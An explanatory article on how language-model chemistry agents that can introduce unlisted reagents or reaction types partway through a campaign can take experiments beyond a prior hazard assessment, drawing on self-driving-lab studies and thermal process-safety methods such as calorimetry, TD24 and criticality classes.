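# Open-ended choice of reagents and reaction types by language-model chemistry agents as a source of hazard

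## Reaction campaigns and the chemicals that go into them

A chemistry agent is a language model connected to tools such as literature search, code and laboratory robots. Given a goal, such as finding a better way to make a molecule, it chooses an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. Older laboratory software can do this without a language model, but it searches a set of possible experiments that people fixed before the work began. An agent can propose a chemical or a type of reaction that nobody put in the set. Chemists judge the dangers of an experiment by what they expect to go into the vessel, so an addition partway through can take the work beyond what they assessed and accepted. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and deliberate misuse is a separate subject.

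### What goes into a reaction

The Suzuki coupling is among the most routine reactions in modern synthesis. Drug makers use it to join two pieces of a molecule through a new carbon-carbon bond. One piece carries a halogen atom, often bromine or iodine. The other carries a boronic acid group, which is a boron atom with two hydroxyl groups attached. Palladium inserts between the first piece and its halogen, takes the second piece from the boron, and releases the two pieces joined together. A small amount of palladium is enough because it can then repeat the process.

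| Role | In a Suzuki coupling | What it contributes | Why a chemist might swap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The piece with the halogen | The molecule that the chemist wants to change | Iodides react faster than bromides, and bromides much faster than chlorides |
| Reagent | The boronic acid | The second piece; the reaction uses it up | Some boronic acids lose their boron before they can couple; related boron salts do so less |
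| Catalyst | Palladium, with a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal and tunes it) | A faster route to the product | Nickel costs less; a different ligand can get a sluggish halide to react |
| Base | Often potassium carbonate | Lets the second piece move from boron to palladium | A weak base may do too little, and a strong one may attack other parts of the molecule |
| Solvent | Toluene, dioxane, dimethylformamide, water | Brings everything into contact and spreads the heat | Something will not dissolve, or the solvent is toxic or boils too low |
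| Additive | For example, a salt that carries the base from a watery layer into an oily one | A fix for one particular nuisance | The nuisance has gone, or a different one has turned up |

Chemists use these labels loosely. The substrate is whichever starting material the chemist is most interested in, and many chemists call any chemical from a bottle a "reagent". The choices also depend on one another, since a base that works well in water may hardly dissolve in toluene. Chemists therefore vary several things together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten ligands, five bases and six solvents make 300 combinations at a single temperature.

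Roles are an incomplete guide to safety because they describe only what each chemical is meant to do. The base is added to act on the boron compound, but it also comes into contact with the solvent, the product and any leftover material. Two solvents can work equally well with the palladium catalyst but behave quite differently with the base.

A reaction class is a family of reactions that make the same kind of change to a molecule. Suzuki couplings, which use palladium to join a halide to a boronic acid, form one class. The Heck reaction joins the same sort of halide to an alkene (a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond), and the Sonogashira coupling joins it to an alkyne (a triple bond), usually with copper alongside the palladium. Changing the base in a Suzuki coupling doesn't change its class, but replacing the boronic acid with an alkyne does, even though the halide, the palladium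 and possibly the solvent stay the same. The boundaries between classes are partly convention, and some chemists would group all three reactions as palladium cross-couplings. Amide coupling, which joins an acid to an amine, is outside that group under any convention.

Chemists usually judge the outcome of a reaction by yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting material could have given. A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal, in which earlier results decide later experiments. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) describe a small one in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*. Chemists working with Chemma, a language model trained on reaction data, looked for a ligand and a solvent for a previously unreported Suzuki coupling. They found a suitable pair within 15 runs and isolated the product in 67%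 yield. People took part throughout the campaign, and the review rightly does not count it as autonomous work.

### The loop and the two kinds of chooser

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment prepares and measures it, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines such a laboratory as one that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments "within a defined experimental domain". At the fourth of Kumar and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, a system similarly chooses and runs experiments inside "a predefined safe domain". Under both definitions, somebody has already set the limits of the domain.

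Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built about the simplest experimental loop that still uses real liquids. Their robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water in a small well, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The task was to choose four volumes, x, with a fixed total, so that the instrument's readings, S(x), came as close as possible to three target values, y. Whatever chooses the volumes has no formula for S and has to learn about it from 48 successive trials per campaign, which take about four hours.

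One of the two choosers was a numerical optimizer of the usual kind, a Bayesian one. It began with 12 random mixtures. From the results it fitted a statistical model that gives, for every mixture not yet tried, a predicted reading and a measure of how unsure the prediction is. It then scored the untried mixtures by expected improvement:

EI(x) = E( max(0, f(x) − b) )

Here f(x) is how good the mixture x is, b is the best result so far, and E is the average over the range of results the model predicts. Results worse than b count as zero rather than as losses, so an uncertain mixture with a chance of doing very well can outrank a safe, mediocre one. The robot makes the mixture with the highest score, the optimizer refits the model, and the cycle repeats.

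The other chooser was an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5. It received the full history of trials and could write and run its own code before naming the next mixture. The quantities were labelled only x and y in the prompt, so the model had no indication that it was mixing colours. It tried equal volumes first, then each liquid alone, and then fitted curves of its own choosing. The agent matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 trials. The Bayesian optimizer needed 21 and 34 for the first two and missed the third. Each chooser ran only one campaign per target, so this is thin evidence for ranking them. The optimizer also chose its first 12 mixtures at random, before it had a model to work with, and the agent matched two of the targets in fewer trials than that.

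Each chooser could change only four volumes, and this shared limit matters more for safety than the differences between them. The optimizer could only choose values of x, which has four components, and no value of x could add another chemical, such as vinegar. The agent could reach the robot only through a tool for submitting values of the same x.

Using a language model does not automatically introduce open-ended choice, meaning the freedom to propose an experiment with a chemical or reaction type outside a set fixed beforehand. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives an example much closer to real synthesis, in which a language model steers a palladium-catalysed coupling by choosing a ligand, a base, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. The prompt lists the allowed values and tells the model to use only labels that appear word for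 word in the list. One version replaces the reagents' names with codenames, which removes much of what the model might otherwise recall about them. A written instruction is a weaker restriction than a vector with four components, because a language model can always write a name that is not on the list, and something other than the instruction has to reject it.

A language-model agent and a Bayesian optimizer can also work together. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent set up and supervised campaigns, while a Bayesian optimizer made most of the individual choices. For a five-day campaign on a light-driven reaction, an operator supplied files listing the available chemistry. The agent turned them into seven adjustable settings, including the photocatalyst, the oxidant and the light intensity. Over 23 valid experiments, which used only chemicals from the operator's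 files, the best yield rose from 30% to 59%.

In a second campaign by the same team, the task was to mix two listed ingredients, ethanol and a detergent, so that a droplet would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The best mixture reached 67.8°. The agent concluded from the pattern of results that the two ingredients were unlikely to reach the target, and it recommended a different formulation. An optimizer alone would have kept suggesting new proportions of ethanol and detergent until someone stopped it.

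That advice was sensible, and advice like it is a large part of why chemists want agents. It also went to a human operator, who could think about it before anything new went into the machine. Other systems connect the language model to a wider range of chemistry tools. Two early examples, Coscientist and ChemCrow, have planned and carried out syntheses. An agent does not have to wait for a person to review its recommendation before acting on it.

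### Hazard, risk and how a mixture goes wrong

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard and risk. The American Chemical Society's *RAMP concept for scientific safety* (2018) defines a hazard as "any source of potential damage or harm to a person's health". Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Tetrahydrofuran, another common solvent for Suzuki couplings, is just as flammable in a closed bottle as in an open flask on a hotplate, so the hazard is the same, but the risk is greater on the hotplate. In guidance from the University of Illinois, researchers assess risk by plotting likelihood against severity on a grid that runs from low to unacceptable. According to the guidance, the placement will always be somewhat subjective and will depend on a person's experience in the field.

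A new chemical introduces its hazards to the laboratory as soon as it arrives, but the risk it poses depends on the other chemicals in the vessel, the temperature, the amount, and whether gas can escape.

Many useful reactions give off heat, which normally escapes through the wall of the vessel about as fast as the reaction produces it. Thermal runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than it can escape. The mixture then warms up and reacts faster, which produces still more heat. Cooling tends to fall behind because, according to MAHB, the European Commission's bureau for major industrial accidents, heat production can rise exponentially with temperature, while heat removal rises only linearly. According to HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, the major hazard may be the resulting pressure, which can tear the equipment apart, rather than the temperature itself.

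Decomposition is the breaking apart of a chemical, often because it has become too hot, and it can release heat and gas of its own. A runaway in the intended reaction can warm the mixture enough to set off an unplanned decomposition. HSE advises checking the structure of each molecule for warning signs and names peroxides, nitro compounds and acetylenic compounds, which have a carbon–carbon triple bond. Sonogashira couplings use an alkyne, which has this bond. Chemists handle many such alkynes without incident, so the bond is only a reason to check for a decomposition hazard. If a campaign switches from Suzuki to Sonogashira couplings, that reason arises partway through.

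A reaction that stays at room temperature, or even cools, can still burst its vessel if it produces gas faster than the gas can escape.

Incompatible chemicals react dangerously when combined, even though each may be safe to handle alone. In a plant, this often happens through contamination, when something gets into the wrong tank, and HSE cites the 1984 Bhopal disaster as the notable case. In a reaction campaign, the combination could instead result from a deliberate choice, for example if the agent chooses a solvent that seems better but reacts dangerously with the base.

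Most of this knowledge comes from industrial plants, and self-driving laboratories tend to work on a far smaller scale. A small vessel loses heat more easily and holds less material to spill, so the worst outcomes are less severe. But a small sealed vessel can still burst, and the light-driven campaign that Möller and colleagues describe ran unattended overnight. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety must move to the forefront of the field's research as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry, and says accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

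The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a standard American guide, tells researchers to examine the safety data sheet of each chemical they do not know from experience. If a campaign's chemicals are listed in advance, someone can do this in an afternoon before the robot starts, and can also check which of them must never be mixed. The advice assumes, however, that a person knows what is about to go into the vessel. If an agent can add chemicals in the twentieth round, in the middle of the night, it is much less clear how much of the earlier review still applies and what would have to replace it.

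## How much an agent may change during a campaign

How much of an earlier safety review still applies depends on what the agent can change. An agent that can only adjust temperature and time uses the same chemicals the reviewer saw, but one that can bring in another solvent can add a chemical the review didn't cover. Agents differ considerably in what they can change, and comparing them requires a clear definition of which chemicals are in the starting set.

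### Inside the set and outside it

A closed search space is a set of possible experiments fixed before the campaign begins. It is usually a grid. Somebody lists the allowed ligands, solvents and so on, and each experiment combines one entry from each list. The set can be infinite, since a range from 20 to 100 °C contains infinitely many temperatures. But anyone with the lists can check whether a proposed experiment belongs to the set without running it.

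Open-ended choice means that the agent is free to use chemicals that occur nowhere in the set or reaction types outside it.

An experiment can also fall outside S even when all its chemicals are in K. It might use a listed mixture at a temperature above the listed range, or combine two listed chemicals that somebody deliberately kept apart. Neither case involves open-ended choice, but either could be dangerous, and software that checks only chemical names would allow both.

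### A space of 1,728 experiments

Möller and colleagues tested several versions of their system, La Agente Óptima, on a set of results that they call the Shields arylation. Direct arylation uses palladium to join an aryl halide (a benzene-like ring with a halogen attached) to a second ring at a carbon that carries only hydrogen, so it needs no boronic acid. Chemists had measured the yield for every combination of 12 ligands, 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations:

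12 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

The number of experiments a change adds is a poor guide to how much new chemistry it introduces. A fourth temperature would add 576 unlisted experiments, but each would use a mixture already in the set at another temperature. A fifth solvent would add fewer, 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432, but it would come into contact with 12 ligands, 4 bases, the palladium source and two starting materials. A chemist would have to check those 19 new pairings, as well as any with the reaction's products.

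The size of the original set is also a poor guide to its hazards. *A multi objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization* also describes a space of 1,728 combinations, but for a quite different reaction, which uses nickel and light to couple styrene oxide with an aryl iodide. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) describes a much larger space, for a reaction that attaches a cyanide group. Its 40 catalysts, 10 solvents, 3 cyanide sources, 2 co-solvents, 5 additives and 3 temperatures give 36,000 combinations. This space is hazardous even though it is closed, but closure lets a chemist see the cyanide sources on the list before anything runs.

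### From settings to targets

The arylation set also shows how the possibilities widen as an agent gains freedom.

| Degree of freedom | What the agent may change | Example in the arylation campaign | Experiments this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings only | Numbers such as temperature, time and concentration | One ligand, base and solvent at any listed temperature and concentration | 9 |
| Fixed menu | Settings, and the choice among listed chemicals | Any listed combination | 1,728 |
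| New member | A chemical for a role already on the menu | A fifth solvent | 432 more per solvent |
| New category | A role that nobody planned for | An additive, either present or absent | 1,728 more per additive |
| New reaction class | The kind of change made to the molecule | A Suzuki coupling that gives the same product | No fixed number; the old lists no longer describe the experiment |
| New target | The molecule that the campaign is meant to produce | A different product | No fixed number |

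The robot that mixed food colouring allowed changes only to settings. So did the tests in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), in which a language model and a statistical optimizer worked together on simulated reactions. They could vary temperature, pressure, catalyst loading, time, pH and the fraction of water in the solvent. The same six ranges applied to four kinds of reaction, including Suzuki couplings and Grignard reactions. Grignard reagents react violently with water, yet the water fraction could range from 0 to 1. This was harmless in a simulation, but with real chemicals, changing that one number within its permitted range could have caused an accident. Someone therefore needs to check the ranges even when an agent can change only settings.

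Many language-model systems choose from a fixed list of options. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) compares a language-model optimizer with a Bayesian one in search spaces where every combination can be listed in advance. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, the model is prompted to propose five new combinations at a time for a direct arylation, with a limit of 50 tests.

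*ChemBOMAS* (Han, Ai and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a less direct role. The model ranks the categories of chemical by how much they are likely to matter, then sorts the members of each category into groups with similar properties. Each region of the search space combines one group from each category, so if category i has qᵢ groups, there are q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ regions, which do not overlap and together cover exactly the original space. The system then concentrates its search on the promising regions. The model can steer the search away from a solvent but cannot add one.

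Benchmarks based on recorded results can't show what an agent would do with more freedom. In the arylation test, software looked up the yield of each proposed combination in a hidden table that covered only four solvents, so an agent could not have obtained a yield for a fifth. Within those limits, the version of La Agente Óptima that its developers favour found the highest yield in all three runs, each limited to 60 attempts.

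Whether an addition counts as a new member of an existing category or as a new category depends on how somebody organized the menu. A sixth additive would be a new member in the cyanide reaction, which has a column for additives, but a new category in the arylation set, which has no such column. When La Agente Óptima failed to reach its target with ethanol and a detergent, it suggested either choosing a different detergent (a new member) or adding a third ingredient (a new category), but neither suggestion went into the machine.

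Chemma searched for a ligand and a solvent in 15 runs. It chose from a fixed menu if the candidates were listed beforehand, but could add new ligands and solvents if the model was allowed to name its own. Coscientist, which searched the web and designed its own experiments, is the most likely example of an agent that could introduce new reaction classes.

This scale is separate from autonomy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, rank agents by the widest feedback loop they can complete without human intervention. Assistants are at the lowest level, followed by agents that revise their work using computed results, agents that respond to physical experiments, and agents that pursue a scientific agenda. The food-colouring agent chose its own physical experiments but could change only four volumes. A chatbot can suggest any chemical and still be at the bottom of the autonomy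 scale, because a person has to decide whether to use the chemical. The risk of an unreviewed chemical going into a vessel is greatest when an agent has both high autonomy and a free choice of chemicals.

### When the agent draws the boundary

So far, people have set the boundary. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which a synthetic chemist chooses the initial space based on conditions that worked for similar reactions, knowledge of the mechanism, and intuition. One such space had 180,000 combinations. La Agente Óptima takes over much of this work.

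A person gives the system a goal in ordinary language. A coordinating agent passes the job to a specialist agent, which writes a program containing the search space and the rules of the campaign. The program runs the Bayesian optimizer over that space. The coordinating agent intervenes when something breaks or the results require a decision, and it can revise the search space.

In one campaign the task was to find phosphines, a common family of ligands, with particular electronic properties. A phosphine has three groups attached to a phosphorus atom, and the operator supplied 12 groups to choose from. The specialist agent wrote a table of all the distinct combinations, allowing repeats and ignoring order:

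(14 × 13 × 12) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 364

The optimizer could only choose rows from this table. The system evaluated 48 rows by quantum-chemical calculation, and the operator told the agent not to use its own chemical judgement to pick candidates after the first eight. Although an agent had written every row, the space was closed because the table was complete before the search began. A chemist could check the table against the 12 groups.

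Two other computational campaigns are harder to classify because the space changed partway through:

- **Laser molecules.** The agent began with 360 candidates assembled from small fragments. After 16 results, it added fragments that resembled those in the best candidates and expanded the space to 2,592. All the fragments came from published catalogues that allow 462,672 combinations.
- **Porous crystals for separating xenon from krypton.** The first space had 2,800 combinations, of which only 420 could be built, and half of the first 30 evaluations went to impossible ones. With the operator's agreement, the agent replaced it with 109 buildable structures. The new list was far smaller, but it drew on 19 connecting pieces instead of the original ten, so it included structures that had never been in the first space.

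The laser campaign went beyond its 360 starting candidates but stayed within the catalogues. The catalogues are the more useful boundary for judging safety, provided that somebody has reviewed them. An agent's effective search space is everything it can reach by changing its boundaries without permission, so the boundary that matters is the outermost one it can't move. In the crystal campaign, the agent needed the operator's decision before it could use the new list. If it could have made the change alone, its effective search space would have included the whole database that supplied the extra pieces.

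A campaign can also go beyond its initial limits without a language model. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a project with two successive searches, in which 18 catalysts selected in the first were included in the menu for the second. The second menu was fixed when that search began, but nobody could have written it before seeing the first search's results. A reviewer could have checked a definite list between the two searches.

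La Agente Óptima could change less on the physical machines. The ethanol campaign began with a range of up to 60% ethanol by volume, but the equipment could reach only about 50%. The operator explained the limit and approved a narrower range, which added no new experiments to review.

For the light-driven reaction, the operator's files named nine chemicals, including five photocatalysts, and the operator told the agent in a message not to change the vials. The robot's control software also allows an agent to request a new set of chemicals, but not while a campaign is running. A technician must then load the vials and sign for them at the machine. In effect, the agent was limited to the bottles on the robot, and only a person could change them. The software's checks of names, registry numbers, positions and volumes can catch a misidentified chemical or an impossible layout, but they don't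 establish that the chemicals are safe together.

Möller and colleagues imagine a future version in which the researcher gives the goal, the available resources, what may vary and the constraints, and the agent defines the space itself. If the available resources are nine bottles, a chemist can review them before the campaign, but if they are the whole stockroom, the space may be closed in principle and still far too large for anyone to have reviewed its combinations. Möller and colleagues also say that fixed safety interlocks and explicit human authorization should continue to limit agents with laboratory access.

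### Four changes that are hard to classify

How closed a space is in practice depends partly on how precisely its labels describe what is in the bottles. Suppose the laboratory runs out of tetrahydrofuran and buys more from another supplier. If the menu says only "tetrahydrofuran", the new bottle is in the set. But suppliers sell the solvent both with and without a stabilizer that slows the formation of peroxides, which can explode, so the new bottle may age quite differently from the old one. A menu that specified the stabilized grade would exclude the unstabilized one.

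Raising a concentration above the listed values takes the experiment outside S, but it isn't open-ended choice, since it introduces no new chemical or reaction type. It can still be a serious change, because there is less solvent to absorb the heat of the reaction and the mixture may get hotter than expected.

The usual way of writing a search space leaves out the order of addition. The arylation menu has no entry for order, so two experiments that combine the same things in a different sequence count as the same experiment. Order can affect safety. Pouring water into concentrated acid can make the mixture boil and spit, which is why chemistry students are taught to add the acid to the water. In the light-driven reaction, the agent sent named quantities to the robot and the robot's own software carried out the procedure, so the agent had little scope to rearrange the steps. An agent that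 writes the procedure itself could change the order without changing any entry in the search space. The only way to cover such changes is to treat the procedure as part of what was fixed beforehand.

The last case is a reagent that forms in the vessel. Many reactions depend on one, but search spaces list only the inputs. In the light-driven campaign, trifluoroacetic anhydride supplied a fluorine-containing group only after another listed chemical had activated it. The first experiment gave none of the intended product, and its strongest fluorine signal came from a substance that the agent tentatively identified as a by-product of the anhydride. That experiment was inside the set, since people had chosen both the inputs and the reaction. If an agent proposed combining two listed chemicals to make a new reagent by a reaction that nobody had planned, that would be open-ended choice, because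 the reaction type would be missing from S even though both chemicals were in K.

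## Why a hazard assessment made in advance stops applying

A hazard assessment is a documented judgement, made before the work, of what can go wrong and which limits keep the risk acceptable. The experiments it covers form the assessed set, which may be smaller than the search space. The arylation menu allows 192 mixtures before temperature or concentration is varied, and a laboratory could easily have tested only a few of them for safety. An agent that adds a fifth solvent goes outside both the search space and the assessed set. How much that matters depends on what the assessment established. The part about heat comes down to comparing a few temperatures.

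### Measuring the heat

Testing often starts with differential scanning calorimetry (DSC), in which an instrument warms a few milligrams of a mixture at a steady rate next to an empty reference and records the difference in heat flow. If the sample decomposes and gives off heat, a peak appears. The area under the peak gives the energy released, and the temperature where the peak begins is the onset temperature.

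ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, describes comparing samples from before, during and after a reaction, which are three different mixtures. The guide also warns that the onset temperature depends on the instrument's sensitivity and heating rate. Andriani (2024) points out in *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems* that an apparatus that loses too much heat may show no onset at all.

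For the intended reaction, chemists can use a reaction calorimeter, a stirred vessel of one or two litres that runs the recipe much as a plant would and measures the heat as it comes off. From that heat they calculate the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm if all the heat of its reaction stayed in it:

ΔT = Q / c

Here Q is the heat that a kilogram of the mixture releases, and c is its heat capacity, the heat needed to warm that kilogram by one kelvin. ESCIS gives 100 kJ per kilogram as a typical heat of reaction, enough to warm an organic mixture by about 50 K. A highly energetic decomposition can release 2,000 kJ per kilogram, which corresponds to a rise of 1,000 K, though the vessel would fail or its contents would escape long before the mixture got that hot.

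### If the cooling fails

The energy alone doesn't settle whether a process is safe, since heat also escapes. Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, therefore imagines that the cooling stops at the worst moment and compares four temperatures:

- **Process temperature (Tp):** where the reaction normally runs.
- **Maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR):** the highest temperature the intended reaction can reach without cooling.
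- **TD24:** the temperature from which a decomposition, with no heat escaping, would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate.
- **Maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT):** the boiling point in an open vessel, or the temperature at which a closed one reaches its permitted pressure.

The second of these comes straight from the temperature rise:

MTSR = Tp + X × ΔT

X is the fraction of the reaction left when the cooling stops. If a chemist adds all the reagents at the start, X is 1. If the chemist adds one of them slowly and it reacts immediately, X stays close to 0.

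TD24 needs an estimate of time as well as energy. ESCIS gives a formula for the time to maximum rate (TMR):

TMR = c × R × T² / (q × E)

In this formula, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, E measures how steeply the reaction speeds up on warming, and R is the gas constant. In ESCIS's example, a mixture producing one watt per kilogram at 100 °C would run away in 6.4 hours if it started at that temperature, 56 hours if it started at 75 °C, and about 490 hours if it started at 53 °C. Its TD24 is therefore about 85 °C. Stoessel treats a runaway as improbable if people have at least 24 hours to regain control, and as highly probable if they have eight hours or less.

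One of ESCIS's accident cases shows why time matters. On a Friday evening, staff at a plant had to leave 2,600 kg of a melted product unstirred in a heated reactor. They knew that about 1% of the product would decompose each day at 90 °C, and they accepted the loss. The reactor burst on Sunday evening. The 1% figure was right for a laboratory sample that stayed at 90 °C, but the large mass in the reactor kept its heat and grew steadily hotter.

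Stoessel sorts processes into five criticality classes by the order in which the temperatures fall.

| Class | Order, from low to high | If the cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The mixture stays below boiling and below fast decomposition |
| 2 | MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but with further heating it would decompose before it boiled |
| 3 | MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture boils, which can carry heat away; decomposition stays slow |
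| 4 | MTT, TD24, MTSR | Boiling may hold the temperature down; if it doesn't, fast decomposition follows |
| 5 | TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | The mixture reaches fast decomposition before boiling can hold it |

Processes in the first two classes normally need no special measures, those in the next two need technical safeguards such as backup cooling, and those in class 5 need a new design or emergency measures. Prach and Zhao note in *Review on hazard classification methodology* that the scheme uses only temperatures and may also need pressure when a reaction releases a lot of gas.

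Stoessel works through a reaction in acetone at 40 °C whose temperature rise would be 135 K. The operator adds a reagent over two hours, so at most 30% of the reaction is pending at any time and the peak is 81 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C and TD24 is 130 °C, which puts the process in class 3. If the operator added all the reagent at once, the temperature could reach 175 °C and the process would be in class 4. An agent that changed how the reagent is added could therefore change the class even if it kept the same chemicals.

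### A new solvent in an invented reaction

The numbers in this example are invented. A reaction runs at 40 °C with all its reagents in the vessel from the start. Each litre of the mixture can release 110 kJ. Warming a litre by one kelvin takes 1.8 kJ, which is close to the value per kilogram that Masaryk University (2020) gives for organic solvents.

110 / 1.8 ≈ 61 K

40 + 61 = 101 °C

The solvent boils at 120 °C, and TD24 for the mixture is 150 °C. Even without cooling, the mixture would warm only to 101 °C, which is below both temperatures. The reaction is therefore in class 1, and the assessor approves it.

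Later in the campaign, an agent looking for a better yield changes the solvent. The new solvent has the same boiling point and heat capacity, and the reaction gives off the same heat, so the peak is still 101 °C. But the mixture's TD24 in this solvent is 90 °C, which moves the recipe into class 5. The robot would carry out the same steps at the same temperatures, and the run would look normal as long as the cooling worked.

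ESCIS's rule of thumb is that reactions go two to three times faster for every 10 K of warming. By that rule, if no heat were lost, the mixture in the old solvent would take at least a month to run away, and the new mixture at 101 °C would take roughly 7 to 11 hours. With the new mixture, a cooling failure in the evening could become an explosion before anyone arrived in the morning.

### Why the old finding doesn't carry over

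The example is an instance of a more general argument:

1. A hazard assessment covers a particular set of experiments.
2. The limits it sets depend on the chemicals in those experiments.
3. An agent with open-ended choice can propose an experiment outside the set.
4. Nobody can reliably read the hazard of a mixture off its components.

Therefore, a finding that the old experiments were acceptable doesn't establish that the new one is. The new experiment might well be safe, perhaps even safer than the old ones, but someone has to assess it separately.

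How much a hazard assessment covers depends on how carefully people wrote it. A good one covers foreseeable mistakes as well as the recipe. ESCIS's checklist, for example, includes wrong reactants, wrong feed rates, poor mixing and steps in the wrong order. But an assessment covers only the departures that somebody thought of and worked through, so writing "any suitable solvent" on the form does not extend it to a solvent whose effects nobody has considered.

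A hazard assessment can also stop applying because the equipment changes, even if the chemicals stay the same. In another of ESCIS's cases, a plant had fitted an extra cooling coil and an unusual stirrer for one process and later took the coil out. Six months later, somebody accidentally moved the stirrer to its highest position, where it no longer touched the liquid at the start of a batch. The reactants lay in separate layers during heating, then mixed when the rising liquid reached the stirrer, and the reactor cover ruptured. ESCIS judges that the process was acceptably safe when the plant first assessed it. By the day of the accident, the equipment no longer matched that assessment.

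The thermal limits depend on the chemicals used. In the invented example, 110 kJ would warm a litre of water by only 26 K, to 66 °C, because water has a heat capacity of about 4.2 kJ per litre per kelvin. Replacing water with the organic solvent would raise the peak to 101 °C, even if the reaction gave off the same heat. The boiling point and TD24 can also change.

Some limits do carry over to a new mixture. A heater that physically cannot go above 60 °C has the same limit with any solvent, although whether 60 °C is low enough depends on the mixture. ESCIS recommends building in limits of this kind where possible.

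The argument applies only to agents that can name a new chemical or reaction type and have some way to get it into the vessel. Many agents, like the one that mixed food colouring, cannot do this, so an assessment of everything within their reach continues to apply.

Diluting an unstable compound with a solvent spreads the heat through more material, but it can also lower the temperature at which the compound begins to decompose. Chervin, Evon and Bodman (1997), in *Decomposition of thermally unstable chemicals in solvents*, tested several mercaptotetrazoles, a family of nitrogen-rich compounds, both pure and in seven solvents. Most of the mixtures began to decompose at a lower temperature than the pure compound did. The solvents also changed how the compounds decomposed and how fast, and these effects varied widely.

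The solvent can also be the unstable component. Lam, Vickery and Tuma (2006), working at the drug company Merck, found in *Thermal hazards and safe scale-up of reactions containing dimethyl sulfoxide* that mixtures containing this common solvent could release more energy than the pure solvent and decompose at lower temperatures. In several Merck processes, decomposition began at a temperature low enough to be a hazard. That temperature depended on the other reagents and on how the mixture had been heated before, so a data sheet for pure dimethyl sulfoxide would not give it.

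An industrial case published by Purdue University shows the work involved in checking. Chemists wanted to scale up a reaction that combined this solvent with a strong base. For that one reaction in one solvent, they ran DSC on four samples: the starting material, the product, the mixture at the start of the reaction and the mixture at the end.

This evidence shows that changing the solvent can increase the hazard enough to matter in production, but not how often an ordinary change does so. Chervin and colleagues chose compounds that were already unstable, and chemists had known about the dangers of dimethyl sulfoxide for years.

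Without a test, chemists can still check a molecule's structure for warning signs and use it to estimate roughly how much energy the molecule could release. These methods are good at identifying mixtures that need testing but much less good at showing that a mixture doesn't need it, because chemists can infer little from the amount of energy about the temperature at which it will be released. ESCIS's list of the information needed to predict what a secondary reaction will produce begins with "intuition and knowledge of the chemist".

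### Margins and general rules

One could object that good assessments don't fail so easily, because assessors know their figures are imprecise and leave room for error. The invented reaction, for example, had 49 K between its peak temperature and TD24, which looks generous.

But the margin allows for uncertainty about a mixture that somebody has measured, and in the example the new solvent changed TD24 by 60 K. ESCIS accepts fixed margins for physical operations such as drying and milling, where any heat-producing reaction is unwanted, but rejects applying them to other situations. It says that measurement errors, variations in quality and above all catalytic effects can matter as much to estimates of the time to runaway as a change of several tens of degrees. An impurity could therefore remove most of a 49 K margin even if the solvent stayed the same. The standards body ASTM publishes a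 method for calculating figures such as the time to maximum rate, but says it should not be used to predict actual performance.

General rules, such as staying 100 °C below the temperature at which decomposition appears, hold up better than margins set for a particular process. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* applies a margin of this size to T2 Laboratories, a small Florida company whose reactor exploded in 2007. Applying the rule would have revealed the problem. Decomposition appeared at about 200 °C, so the limit would have been 100 °C, but T2 routinely let the reaction reach about 190 °C.

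The rule would still apply to a new solvent, but the figure of 200 °C would not, so a chemist would have to measure the new mixture before the rule could give a limit. A few rules need no such measurement, for example that the heater switches off and the feed stops if the temperature climbs unexpectedly. An assessment made up of rules like these will still apply after more of an agent's changes than a list of approved temperatures will. The objection is right to that extent, although stopping the heater and the feed does little once all the reagents are in the vessel and reacting.

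### Chemists improvise too

People also change recipes partway through, often without a new assessment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a fuel-additive maker that altered its recipe in each of its first 10 full-scale batches, three of which gave off heat unexpectedly. T2 later increased the batch size by a third, and investigators found no record of any further analysis. They also found no evidence that T2 ever did the formal hazard study that a design consultant had said was needed. The cooling failed during batch 175, and the resulting explosion killed four people and injured 32.

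Jeskie (2013), in *Introducing the ACS Publication "Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories"*, reports that after an explosion at Texas Tech University, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that no comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards existed for research laboratories. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* assumes that research tasks vary and offers tools for recognizing large and small changes. Stuart, in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, describes a workshop where some participants said their laboratories did not document risk assessments at all. Participants wanted methods that took no more than five minutes.

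A hazard assessment of one solvent doesn't cover another, whether a person or an agent makes the change. A fair and realistic comparison for an agent is a busy chemist with a partial assessment and some experience, not an imaginary one who repeats the full assessment every time.

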